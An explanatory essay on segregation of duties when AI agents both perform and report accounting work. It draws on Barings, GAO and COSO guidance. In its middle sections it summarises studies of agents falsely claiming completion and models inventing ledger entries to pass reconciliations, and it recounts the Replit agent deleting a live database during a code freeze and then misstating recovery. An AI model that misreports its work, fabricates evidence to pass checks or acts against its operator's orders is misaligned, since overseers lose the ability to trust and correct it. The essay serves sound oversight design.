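# Segregation of duties and the four-eyes principle when AI agents perform and report work

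## How internal control divides a transaction

Segregation of duties is a rule of internal control, the procedures by which an organisation keeps its operations on course, its accounts reliable and its assets safe. The rule splits each transaction among several people, so that whoever carries out a payment, a purchase or a trade does not also approve it, record it in the accounts and check the result. The related four-eyes principle requires a second person to examine and approve an action before it takes effect. Both rules come from bookkeeping and banking, and rest on the assumption that the parties to a transaction are different people with different interests. An AI agent, meaning a language-model system that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a shell, a browser or an accounting system, can perform all these duties in a single run.

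### Four duties in one supplier payment

Accountants distinguish four duties in a transaction. Authorising means approving the transaction. Executing means carrying it out, and includes custody, which is holding the asset concerned, such as cash, stock or the password to the bank account. Recording means entering the transaction in the books. Checking means comparing the books afterwards with something the bookkeeper did not write. When the check compares two records of the same events kept by different parties, it is called a reconciliation. A common example is comparing the firm's ledger with the bank's statement.

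Suppose a factory owes a supplier $18,400 for pumps. The production manager confirms that the factory ordered and received the pumps, then authorises the payment. A cashier in the finance office, the only employee who can move money out of the bank account, makes the transfer. A bookkeeper records the $18,400 payment in the supplier's account. At the end of the month, a controller who took no part in these steps checks the transfer against the ledger and examines the paperwork for a sample of payments. Each of the four leaves a record that the others cannot alter.

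If the manager also does the cashier's job, he can invent a supplier, approve its invoice and pay the money into his own account. The books will correctly record that $18,400 left the bank for the named supplier, and the bank reconciliation will balance. To discover the fraud, someone has to check whether the pumps on the invoice actually arrived.

A cashier who also keeps the books can transfer money to herself and record it as a bank charge or a second instalment on a equipment purchase. The ledger then agrees with the bank statement, and the controller will find the theft only by checking the payee and noticing that the approval is missing. If the cashier does the reconciliation instead of the bookkeeping, she doesn't need a false entry. She can pay herself, leave the payment out of the ledger, and report each month that the two records match, as long as nobody else checks the bank statement.

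The bookkeeper has no access to money, so she is less tempted to abuse a second duty of checking. But she would be reviewing her own postings, and $14,800 typed for $18,400 can go unnoticed for a long time. If the controller also authorises payments, he can approve an inflated invoice from a friend's firm and then be the one who checks it.

Auditors call two duties incompatible if one party holding both could cause an error or fraud and also conceal it. A cashier who cannot touch the books or the reconciliation can still steal, but someone else will find the theft when reconciling the books with the next bank statement. Separating duties therefore mostly shortens the time a theft can stay hidden, which discourages people from trying.

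### Different steps, the same step, the same moment

Segregation of duties assigns different steps of a transaction to different people. The four-eyes principle assigns two people to the same step. A maker prepares the transfer, and a checker approves or rejects it before the bank acts on it. They can work separately, so the maker can prepare a payment in the morning and the checker can approve it that afternoon from another city. The two-person rule is stricter because both people must be present and act at the same time, as with a vault that opens only with two keys held by different employees.

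Segregation of duties and the four-eyes principle guard against different things, though people often treat them as stronger and weaker versions of one control. A second person checking a payment can stop a wrong amount or account number before the money goes, whereas a month-end reconciliation finds the error only afterwards. But if the invoice is forged, a checker who sees only what the maker put on the screen is relying on the same forgery. Segregation supplies a separate source, because the production manager knows whether any pumps came. The two-person rule for a vault protects access to the cash but does little to ensure that the cash count in the ledger is right.

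Many firms combine the four-eyes principle with segregation of duties, requiring a second signature on large transfers and a reconciliation by someone who signs nothing. But the number of signatures can overstate how well a payment was checked. If two directors sign a payment and both rely on the same clerk's spreadsheet, they have only one source of information between them.

### Why a second party helps

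A second party catches honest mistakes, but how many it catches depends heavily on its independence. If the maker gets a fraction *p* of payments wrong and the checker misses a fraction *q* of those mistakes, the share of payments that go out wrong is *p* × *q*. With *p* at 2% and *q* at 10% (invented figures), the checker reduces wrong payments from 20 in every thousand to 2.

That multiplication holds only if the checker's oversights are unrelated to the causes of the maker's mistakes. Suppose a fraction *c* of the mistakes come from a shared cause, such as an outdated price list that both people consult, and the checker passes all of these. The share of transactions that go out wrong is then *p* × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*). With *c* at one half, this is 11 in a thousand, more than five times the rate with unrelated errors. Adding a third person who uses the same price list lowers the rate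 only to about 10 in a thousand, and adding more such people can't lower it below *p* × *c*. A checker who works from a different source, such as the supplier's written quotation, brings the rate below that limit.

A thief, unlike someone who makes random mistakes, will aim for whatever the checker overlooks. Separating duties deters fraud by forcing the thief to find an accomplice, who may refuse or report him. Suppose a fraud would bring in *G*, which the two would share equally, and that the thief would lose *L* in wages, reputation and legal trouble if exposed. If the colleague he approaches agrees with probability *a* and otherwise reports him, he can expect to gain only when *a* × *G*/2 is greater than (1 − *a*) × *L*. For a fraud worth $100,000 and a loss of $200,000 on exposure, he would need to be more than 80% sure that his colleague would agree, even ignoring the risk that somebody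 catches them both later. If the colleague is a subordinate who does as he is told, *a* is close to one and the separation deters hardly anyone.

There is some evidence that people do report fraud. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' biennial survey, covers 2,402 cases that investigators worked on between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, and 55% of the tips came from employees. It is unknown how many of those employees had been asked to join the fraud, and a survey of this kind misses frauds that were abandoned because a colleague refused.

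In 12% of ACFE's cases, the fraudster had shown a warning sign that ACFE labels control issues or an unwillingness to share duties. This sign and a refusal to take holidays are among the four associated with the longest-running frauds. For each of the four, the median fraud lasted at least 18 months before detection, compared with 12 months for all cases. A person on holiday has to let someone else do the job, which briefly segregates duties even if nobody intended it.

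### The Green Book, COSO and the limit of collusion

American federal agencies follow a written version of these rules, *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government*, known as the Green Book. It is published by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, and GAO says the current edition (2025) is effective from fiscal year 2026. The private-sector counterpart is the *Internal Control – Integrated Framework* of the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a joint body of five American accounting and auditing associations. Companies listed in the United States commonly use this framework to assess their controls over financial reporting. The trade outlet MeriTalk reported that the 2025 revision continues to align the Green Book with COSO's text.

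The Green Book distinguishes preventive controls from detective ones, which differ mainly in timing. A preventive control, such as an approval before payment, stops a transaction from going wrong, while a detective control, such as a reconciliation, finds the problem afterwards. In the 2025 edition, GAO tells agencies to prioritize prevention and adds requirements on fraud, improper payments and information security. Prevention is preferable for payments because if a reconciliation turns up a false transfer three weeks late, the agency has to try to recover the money. Segregation of duties serves both purposes. Separating the cashier from the approver helps prevent false payments, and having a third person do the reconciliation helps detect them.

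Under the 2014 edition of GAO's internal control standards, managers should divide the work of authorising transactions, processing and recording them, reviewing them, and handling the assets, so that no one person controls every key part. Where an office has too few staff to separate incompatible duties, managers should design an alternative control that addresses the same risk. Auditors call this a compensating control, and the usual example is the owner of a small firm who opens the bank statements herself. GAO notes that segregation reduces the risk of management override, in which a manager uses rank to get round a control, but cannot eliminate it because two or more employees may collude. The 2025 edition again has a separate heading for segregation of duties, under Principle 10, which covers the design of control activities.

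Acting together to defeat a control that relies on separation is collusion, and it is common. Two or more people took part in 49% of the frauds that ACFE collected. The losses rise steeply with the number of people:

| Perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss | Middle half of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | $12,000 to $250,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | $35,000 to $580,000 |
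| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | $65,000 to $1,600,000 |

ACFE suggests that the gap is "likely due in part" to the greater ability of several people to evade controls. That is plausible and fits what GAO concedes, but the figures do not separate this effect from other explanations. Large schemes may need more people to carry them out. The type of fraud also matters. Corruption, which usually involves one person paying and another receiving, had a median loss of $150,000, compared with $100,000 for the theft or misuse of assets, and more than half of the corruption cases involved several perpetrators. The survey also covers only frauds that someone discovered, so it would not include a conspiracy that defeated every control.

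The accomplice may also be outside the organisation. In ACFE's cases, the median loss was $200,000 where the co-conspirators were other employees, $240,000 where they were vendors and $372,000 where they were customers. In the pump example, the supplier could overcharge and split the difference with the production manager. Different people at the factory would still perform the four duties, and all the records would agree, because the price was already inflated when the first record was made.

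### Barings, 1995

The standard teaching case on fraud is the collapse of Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old. Administrators took it over on 26 February 1995, after one of its employees had lost more than twice the bank's capital at a subsidiary, Barings Futures Singapore. The government ordered an inquiry, which produced the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995). The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) summarises the findings and lists the lack of separation between front and back office first among the failures in Singapore.

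The front office of a trading firm makes the trades. The back office confirms them with the other side, records them, pays for them and reconciles the firm's figures with those of the exchange and the bank. At Barings in Singapore, Nick Leeson was general manager and head trader, and he ran both offices. Barings allowed him to trade for the firm only by "switching", which meant buying a futures contract on either the Singapore or the Osaka exchange, selling the equivalent contract on the other, and keeping the small difference in price. A matched pair like this carries little risk. For two and a half years, Leeson instead took large unmatched bets on Japanese shares and bonds, and sold options without authority.

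Running the back office let Leeson hide the results. *Not Just One Man*, a case study that draws on the inquiry, reports that his office opened account 88888 in July 1992, nominally for trades that staff could not reconcile at once. He had a systems consultant remove the account from the daily reports that went to London. He then used cross-trades, deals on the exchange floor in which one firm acts for both the buying and the selling account. After such a trade, he would tell the settlement staff to split it into smaller trades in the firm's own system and change the prices. On 23 January 1995, for example, account 88888 bought 3,000 share-index contracts from a switching account at 17,810 on the floor, but the firm's records showed an average price of 18,815. The change gave the switching account a paper profit of 1,508 million yen and left the matching loss in account 88888, which London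 did not see. Over four trading days that month, such entries moved a net 2,245 million yen.

Settlement clerks, not Leeson, typed these entries, and a consultant altered the reports, so on paper several people took part in each transaction. But the clerks worked for Leeson, whose trades they were recording. Dividing the work among them did not separate the duties, because nobody in the Singapore back office had the standing to refuse him. The inquiry did not settle whether anyone knowingly helped him. Kenneth Clarke, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, told the House of Commons that the Board had been unable to establish whether Leeson acted alone because of legal obstacles to obtaining information from Singapore (Hansard 1995).

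Barings' internal auditors reviewed the Singapore office in August 1994 and warned that Leeson's position was "an excessive concentration of powers". *Not Just One Man* lists the four duties they wanted him to give up: supervising the back-office staff, signing cheques, signing off the reconciliation with the Singapore exchange, and signing off the bank reconciliations. In the terms used above, the first is recording, the second is part of executing, and the last two are checking. A regional manager told the auditors that Leeson would stop at once, but Leeson kept all four duties. Senior managers also rejected the idea of having an experienced person run the back office, saying there was too little work for a full-time post.

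The delay greatly increased Leeson's cumulative loss, which rose from £23 million at the end of 1993 to £208 million at the end of 1994 and £827 million by 27 February 1995. About three quarters of the £827 million came in the last two months. Closing the positions brought the total to £927 million, against recorded capital of roughly £350 million. The Reserve Bank of Australia remarks that Barings might have survived if anyone had discovered the loss in December. An independent back office in the autumn would have had a fair chance of discovering it by then, though that is a judgement made with hindsight.

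When there is too little work for a full-time post, a firm should use a compensating control, and head office in London was well placed to supply one because it was sending the money. Leeson needed cash to cover his losses at the exchange and asked head office for it. According to Clarke's account in Hansard, London advanced the funds without independently checking the requests or trying to reconcile them to known trading positions. Managers believed they were lending to clients, and did not ask why clients who had put up about £31 million in collateral needed more than £300 million. London also received some information about the hidden account, in a file on the deposits that the exchange required, but nobody analysed it. The external auditor in Singapore had judged the subsidiary's controls satisfactory.

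## What is lost when one agent does the work and reports it

Suppose the factory that bought the pumps gives accounts payable, the work of paying suppliers, to an AI agent with access to the invoice inbox, the supplier file, the bank account and the ledger. The finance manager tells it to clear the week's invoices. The agent reads 40 invoices, worth $312,600 in total. The pump supplier's invoice for $18,400 carries a note that the supplier has changed banks, so the agent updates the account number in the supplier file. It then releases the payments, posts the entries, reconciles the ledger with the bank statement and reports "all paid and reconciled".

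### Forty invoices in one run

| Step | Duty | What the agent works from |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts 40 invoices for payment | Authorising | The invoices |
| Changes the pump supplier's bank details | Authorising, since the change decides who gets the money | A note on the invoice |
| Releases the payments | Executing | The invoices and the changed supplier file |
| Posts the entries | Recording | Its own payments |
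| Reconciles the ledger with the bank | Checking | Its own entries and the bank statement |
| Reports "all paid and reconciled" | None | Its own earlier steps |

Suppose a thief forged the note about the new bank. The agent takes the same steps, and $18,400 goes to the thief. The ledger shows a payment to the pump supplier and the bank statement shows the same amount going out. If the agent also compares the account number on the statement with the one in the supplier file, they match too, because the agent changed the file a few minutes earlier. The manager reads the same four words she would have read if the note had been genuine. She will probably learn of the theft when the supplier phones about an unpaid bill.

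Clerks also fall for forged bank details, but a controller who took no part in the payment can check last year's contract, see that the account number has changed and ring the supplier. The agent could check the contract too, but the manager can't tell from its report whether it did.

Software companies already offer agents that can both do and report some accounting work. Anthropic's *Reconcile transactions across your accounts*, a how-to page for its Cowork agent, describes how a user can supply bank exports and ledger files and ask for a reconciliation report, correcting journal entries, or both. A user who asks for both has the same agent do the recording and the checking. KPMG warns in *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) that chains of agents can undermine segregation of duties by merging roles that firms used to keep apart. It adds that the risk grows when the agents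 share a model, because one flaw can then bias all of them.

### Four ways a report goes wrong

In the case of the forged note, the agent made an honest error and repeated it in its report. The report matches everything in the run record, the system's log of the agent's actions, but is wrong about who got the money.

A true report can still omit something the reader needed to know. If the note was genuine and all 40 suppliers received their money, "all paid and reconciled" is true, but most finance managers would want to know that the agent had changed a supplier's bank account because of a line on an invoice.

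An agent can also claim work it did not do, such as reporting the accounts as reconciled when it never opened the bank statement. It can also make up evidence to satisfy a check. If the ledger and the bank differ by $1,260, the agent can post a $1,260 bank charge that the bank never made. The balances then match, much as they did for the cashier who recorded her theft as a bank charge.

A reviewer can find the unmentioned change of bank details and the statement the agent never opened by comparing the report with the run record. The forged note and the invented bank charge are harder to find this way, because the record shows an ordinary update and an ordinary posting. To find them, someone has to ask the supplier about the note or look for the charge on the bank's own statement.

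A report can contain errors, omissions or claims of undone work without any intent to deceive. *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper on monitoring agents while they run, defines a false report of success without reference to intent. The definition uses two yes-or-no judgments, scored 1 for yes and 0 for no. φ_exec is whether the log supports the conclusion that the agent completed the task as required, and φ_report is whether the final report claims or strongly implies completion. The report is unfaithful when φ_exec < φ_report, meaning the log scores 0 and the report scores 1. An agent that fails and admits it scores 0 on both, so its report counts as faithful. The agent that paid the thief would probably score 1 on both, so its report would count as faithful too.

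Made-up evidence is harder to explain as an accident, since the false entry exists only because a check required an entry. A clerk who made up evidence would usually be committing fraud, but a model may do it just because it learned in training to get past checks, without aiming to mislead anyone. Researchers have not settled how to tell this learned tendency from an intent to deceive, but the manager can reject the entry either way.

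### Rates of false and accurate reporting

Most measurements come from programming and customer service, where researchers can compare a report with a log or a database. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) used SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. The team drew 500 sessions at random, took one report from each where they could, and kept 435. One researcher compared every claim about the work with the agent's earlier actions and their results, and a second verified the judgments. A claim counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what they established, but not merely because a test was missing.

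*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested twelve models on long but feasible reviews of files, such as a security audit of a billing service. Each model ran 20 times on each of five tasks, except for one model that refused three of the tasks, which left 1,140 runs. The study used a lenient test of reading, counting a file as covered if the agent had seen a single line that occurred in no other file. Even so, the agents missed at least one file in 774 runs. An AI model with the list of missed files then sorted the reports from those runs into false claims of a complete review, silence about the gap, and admissions.

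*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, a workshop paper (Advani, 2026), covers actions closer to payments. In one example, an airline's agent tells a customer that it has refunded $686 to a card, but the database contains no such refund. Advani took 9,876 simulated customer-service runs in which a program had checked the final database state, and classified the agent's closing message in the 1,730 that failed. A second set came from personal-app tasks, such as shopping and payments, in which older models like GPT-4o recorded "success" or "fail" in a database field when they finished.

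| Source | What the percentages cover | Accurate | False or misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 435 reports on real coding work | 63% (no unfaithful claim found) | 37% |
| Smyth and colleagues | 774 incomplete file reviews | 20% | 80% |
| Advani, customer service | 1,730 failed tasks | 44% | 36% (a further 21% were ambiguous) |
| Advani, personal apps | 1,879 failed tasks with a recorded status | 24% | 76% |

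The rows are not comparable. The coding row covers both good and bad work, and a report there counts as unfaithful if any claim in it fails. The other rows cover only runs in which the agent had something to admit. In 45% of all 1,140 file reviews, the agent either opened every file or disclosed that it hadn't.

Models differed widely in how often they disclosed that they hadn't finished. Claude Opus 5 did so in 25 of its 61 incomplete reviews and GPT-5.6-luna in 3 of 78. The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of these, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed 77%, but their readers knew that someone still had to check the files.

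Smyth and colleagues caution against applying their rates to all agent work. They designed the tasks to demand thoroughness, partly because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. Processing forty short invoices may be easier than the tasks they tested, while a year-end close with thousands of documents would be more similar to them.

AI companies now look for the same fault in their own models and discuss it in system cards, the safety documents they publish with a release. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its 2026 cards for the Claude 5 models, and acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on claims from subagents, the helper agents it delegates to, without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding work. These entries show that both developers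 recognise the problem, but they are categories rather than rates, so they can't be compared with the figures in the table.

In the coding sessions, much of the work behind a false report was real. Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them, and 69% overstated what the agent had achieved. In one case an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the work to the wrong repository, and the change reached the right one only after the developer questioned the report. This resembles a payment that passes every check on the amount but goes to the wrong account. Another agent reported a new version as "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the old version. Because the sample includes only claims that users challenged, it leaves out false claims that nobody noticed.

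*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang et al., 2026), a larger study of 20,574 coding sessions, has the same limit. Inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer wanted. That is a share of the recorded problems, not of all sessions.

A manager who reads that a task succeeded should be more confident that it did, but some risk of failure remains. A rough calculation from Advani's customer-service data gives the size of that risk. Of all 9,876 runs, 17.5% failed. If every successful run ended with a claim of success, then 8,762 runs ended with one (8,146 real successes and 616 false ones), and 7% of these had failed. Counting the ambiguous messages as claims of success raises that to 11%. Even a 7% failure rate would be unacceptable for a payment run.

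In telecom support, where the simulated customer can check the result independently, false success made up only 3% of failures, compared with 45% to 48% for airlines and retail. By the same calculation, a claim of success in telecom was wrong about 0.4% of the time. This is consistent with the idea that a second party with its own view of the result keeps reports honest. Advani treats that explanation as only a hypothesis, since telecom was the only domain of this kind, it produced just 15 false successes, and its tasks differ from the others in other ways.

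Smyth and colleagues suggest how training could produce false claims without intent. On easy tasks, a model does the work and reports it. As tasks become longer and more tedious, the work takes more effort but claiming to have done it still takes little, and a grader that sees only a convincing summary will reward the claim whether or not the work was done. They did not test this explanation, but they note that OpenAI blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the reader in 94% of their incomplete reviews.

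### Invented transactions in AccountingBench

Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025) describes AccountingBench, a 2025 bookkeeping benchmark from the New York AI company Penrose. Using one year of financial data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue, Penrose had AI models close the books month after month and compared their balances with those of a certified public accountant. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's. Their errors then accumulated, and overall balances ended up off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

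The models nevertheless kept passing the reconciliation checks. In a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage, readers quoted Penrose's explanation that a model could pass by inventing transactions or pulling in unrelated ones until the numbers added up. Penrose had explicitly told the models not to do this.

A failed reconciliation can mean a missing invoice, a duplicate payment or a theft, and finding out which takes work. Anyone who can write to the ledger can skip that work and make the reconciliation pass by inventing an entry. Human bookkeepers do this too, and accountants call such an entry a plug entry. Dividing the duties doesn't stop a bookkeeper from inventing an entry, but the person who does the reconciliation can ask her for the document behind it. In the benchmark, the same model posted the entry and had to make the books pass the check.

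AccountingBench covers one company and models from 2025, and its 15% figure combines all errors, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from invented entries. Newer models may well keep better books. But access rights let an agent post the entry that makes its own check pass, and a better model with the same access can do it too.

*FinBalance* (2026), a benchmark, gives models bundles of source documents from eight industries and asks for journal entries and a balance sheet. None of the six models got more than 46% of the balance sheets exactly right. To check the work separately from the report, the benchmark also runs each model's entries through an ordinary ledger program and compares the result with the balance sheet the model reported. For four of the models, the accuracy of the ledger's balance sheets and the reported ones differed by 26 to 41 percentage points. Showing the models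 the ledger's results substantially improved the balance sheets they reported, which suggests that many of the errors were honest mistakes in adding up the entries. An accounts-payable agent could likewise post 40 correct entries and then report a total that doesn't follow from them.

### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells an AI agent that writes and runs software on the user's instructions. In July 2025, the agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, even though he had ordered a code freeze, meaning that it should change nothing. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a public post that the agent had deleted data from the live database and called this "unacceptable".

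Lemkin then asked about recovery. According to his posts, which LatestLY reproduces, the agent told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, was impossible. He later found that the rollback worked. If he had believed the agent, he would have given up recoverable data.

This false report made the damage look worse than it was. Studies that count false claims of success would not include it, although it could have harmed Lemkin as much as a false assurance. It is also unclear which of the four faults it was. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin thought the agent might have made up the answer or might not have known about the recovery options.

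The agent's later explanations don't settle the matter. SFist (2025) quotes screenshots in which it called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and wrote that it had "panicked". A language model can produce such statements because they suit a conversation with an angry customer, and the screenshots don't show that they describe what caused the deletion. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an incident database entry, adds that the agent fabricated data to cover up its error. This summary also calls for caution, because an AI system wrote it and the entry mentions permanent data loss, which is hard to reconcile with Lemkin's post about the rollback.

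Masad announced three changes, none of which depends on the agent reporting its work more truthfully: automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but can't change live code.

### What a fuller log leaves open

An agent's steps are usually easier to reconstruct than a clerk's, because the system it runs on can store every file it opened, command it issued and reply it received, with the time of each. A clerk who approves an invoice leaves a signature, and nobody can later establish whether she read the second page. Smyth and colleagues could count the individual lines each agent had seen, which no auditor could do for a human reviewer. If a firm keeps such a log and the agent cannot alter it, an investigator may well learn more about the Friday payment run than if three people had done the work. On this view, the firm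 gives up some separation of duties in return for better evidence.

That is an advantage for investigations, but only if somebody keeps the log and reads it. KPMG tells firms to ask to what extent logs of an agent's key actions are available, and how the firm retains and reviews them. It also warns about shared service accounts, which are logins that several programs use. If the payments agent logs in to the bank through one, the bank's records may not show which program released the money.

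Checking an agent's work takes time, which the firm was trying to save. Yang and colleagues note that the report is often the only account a developer reads before accepting the work. When a user challenged a claim, resolving it took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 35 tool calls, the individual actions an agent takes with its software. A manager who checks every step behind "all paid and reconciled" repeats much of the clerk's job. If the manager checks only when something looks wrong, the forged note will pass, because nothing in the report looks wrong.

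The log may not contain the answer, however carefully someone reads it. Yang and colleagues could not classify 56 of 395 challenged claims, about one in seven, because the records did not establish the state of the work. In the payment run, the log will show that the agent read a note, changed an account number and sent $18,400 to the new account, but it cannot show who owns that account. The controller's phone call to the supplier provides information from outside the run, which a more detailed log of the agent's actions would not supply.

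COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) advises readers to "treat outputs as claims requiring validation, rather than as facts to accept by default", because the output of generative AI is probabilistic and can be confidently wrong. It also states that ordinary segregation of duties in accounting systems remains necessary. Applied to the Friday run, the advice means splitting the four-word report into separate claims and finding a source for each that the agent did not write. The bank's own statement can confirm that 40 payments left the account. Confirmation that the books reconcile needs to come from someone who posted none of the entries and can ask for the document behind any odd one. To confirm that the pump supplier got its money, the controller has to call the supplier, using the phone number in last year's contract rather than the one on the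 invoice.

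## Keeping the record out of the agent's hands

The factory can let the agent keep paying suppliers without letting it record or check the payments. A system the agent can't edit keeps the record, and the controller compares that record with the agent's report and the bank statement. These are detective controls, which find a bad payment only after it is made, so preventing one still requires approval beforehand.

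### From the payment to the comparison

An agent makes a payment by writing a request, such as an instruction to pay $18,400 to a certain account. The platform it runs on passes the request to the bank and returns the bank's reply, so the platform can log every action without the agent's help. A useful entry contains the time, the agent's user name, the run number, the receiving account, the amount and the bank's reference. It is safer to write one entry before sending the request and another when the reply arrives. If the connection fails in between, the log shows a request without a reply, and someone can ask the bank whether the payment went through.

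The entry then has to go somewhere the agent can't change it. An agent with a shell on the machine that stores the log may be able to delete lines from it. GAO notes that managers can grant separate rights to create, read, edit and delete a file. The platform needs only the right to add entries, and the agent's login needs no rights over the log. GAO also suggests separating transaction processing from database management, so whoever runs the payments agent should not administer the log.

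Some systems give each entry a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the entry's text and the previous fingerprint: *hₙ* = *H*(*eₙ*, *hₙ₋₁*), where *eₙ* is the entry and *H* is the function that computes the code. Changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint, so the controller can detect tampering if she keeps her own copy of the latest fingerprint.

If the accounting system posts each payment to the ledger from the bank's confirmation, the agent no longer needs the right to post entries, and it can't invent a $1,260 bank charge to make the balances agree.

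The controller should check that the log shows an action behind each claim in the report, and then look for logged actions that the report leaves out.

There are usually many of these. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, matched the claims in coding agents' final messages to the logs of their actions. They defined omission as the share of logged actions that no claim refers to:

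omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to ÷ all logged actions)

Across 5,115 sessions, reports omitted an average of 90.6% of the agent's actions, mentioning about one in eleven. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. Some omission is unavoidable, since a complete report would be as long as the log. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so the amount a report omits is almost no help in detecting that something went wrong.

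They also compared the reports with the plans agents stated beforehand. When an agent followed its plan, the report tended to match the log. The further the agent departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log (a rank correlation of 0.55). The comparison covers only action types and their order, so it doesn't show that the agents misreported results. Still, a manager who checks a report against the plan she agreed to may find a match even though the agent did something else.

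### Who controls each source

Comparing two records is useful only if the same party could not have written both. The table ranks the sources by how much control the agent has over them, starting with those it controls completely.

| Source | Who controls it | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent report | The agent | What the agent claims to have done | Whether the agent did it |
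| Files the agent wrote, such as a reconciliation sheet | The agent | Figures that someone else can recalculate | Whether the figures match anything outside the file |
| Run record | Whoever operates the platform | Which actions the agent requested, when, and what came back | Whether the factory owed the money |
| Third party's records, such as a bank statement | The bank or the supplier | How much money moved, and to which account | Why the factory paid |

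Evidence can become less reliable when it passes through the agent before reaching the reviewer. If the agent downloads the bank statement and saves it as a spreadsheet, the controller is checking a file the agent wrote. She should download the statement from the bank herself, using her own login.

The run record works well for refuting an agent's claims about its actions. In one session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich read by hand, the agent reported "All tests pass", but the log contained only text searches through the test files. In another, the agent claimed to have opened a request to merge its changes, but the log contained no command that would do so.

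*AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, found nine final reports that the run record did not support, and all nine claimed completion. In four of them, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its program produced the required output, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion conflicted with the record. Claims of success therefore deserve most of the checking, but reports of problems can also be false, as when the Replit agent said that a rollback was impossible.

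A log can also be wrong about the result of an action. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people supervised an agent that ordered a pizza online. One participant believed the log when it listed three items added to the cart, but the shop's page in the browser showed only two.

Even a complete and accurate run record proves only that the agent sent $18,400 and that the bank accepted the instruction. The factory owed the money only if it had ordered the pumps and received them. The purchase order and the warehouse's delivery note are the evidence for that, and the agent should not have permission to edit either.

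An unchecked report can cause trouble long after the run. Yang and colleagues point out that the next developer or agent to take up a task will read the earlier report instead of retracing the actions behind it, so nobody may recheck a false claim that gets through once. Next Friday's payment run should therefore start from the bank's records and the ledger rather than last week's report of "all paid and reconciled".

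### Three tests on forty invoices

Paragraph 10.18 of the Green Book lists three objectives for processing information. Completeness means the records contain every transaction and event that occurred. Accuracy means they contain the right data, entered on time. Validity means every recorded transaction happened, concerned the organisation and followed the prescribed procedures.

Suppose the agent reports 40 payments and one of them has a fault. Different faults need different comparisons:

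| Fault | Test it fails | Comparison that catches it | Comparison that misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent skips a $2,150 invoice | Completeness | Invoices in the mail system against the bank statement | Ledger against bank statement, since both show 39 payments |
| It pays and posts $14,800 on an $18,400 invoice | Accuracy | Invoice against the bank statement | Ledger against bank statement |
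| It posts a $1,260 bank charge that the bank never made | Validity | Ledger against bank statement, line by line | Agent report against ledger |
| It pays for pumps that never arrived | Validity | Invoice against purchase order and delivery note | Ledger against bank statement |

Of the faults in the table, the bank reconciliation the agent reported catches only the invented charge. It misses the others because in each case the ledger correctly records what the bank did. It would also catch a payment that left the bank but never reached the ledger, which was the dishonest cashier's method.

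KPMG gives the three-way match, which compares an invoice with the order and the delivery note, as an example of a task for an agent. If the agent that pays the invoice also does the match, the controller has only the agent's report of the result. An ordinary program that she controls can compare most of the quantities and prices, if the warehouse enters the deliveries itself.

The payment to the bank account in the forged note passes the three-way match because the factory ordered the pumps, they arrived and the amount is right. It fails on accuracy because the account number is wrong. It also fails on validity if the factory's procedure requires a phone call before anyone changes bank details. The controller can catch the wrong number by comparing it with last year's contract, and can check the run record for the change and any approval of it.

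She should also compare individual payments rather than totals. If the agent overpays one supplier by $500 and underpays another by the same amount, the total is still $312,600. According to GAO, a check is generally more precise when it is done at a more detailed level, and when people do it routinely rather than occasionally.

### Relying on the match or doing it again

COSO's 2026 guidance distinguishes relying on an AI output from re-performing the work. Management relies on the AI when the AI's output is part of its evidence that a control over financial reporting works. In COSO's example, an AI matches journal entries (the individual postings in a ledger) to their supporting documents. Management is relying on the AI if a manager approves the posting from the AI's output alone, but not if the AI only suggests matches and the person responsible for the control redoes the matching, for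 all the items or a sample, and documents the review.

A firm that relies on the agent's output should document the prompt, settings and model version, explain how it chose its samples and resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence to show that the control worked. COSO accepts proportionately less evidence if a person re-performs the agent's match.

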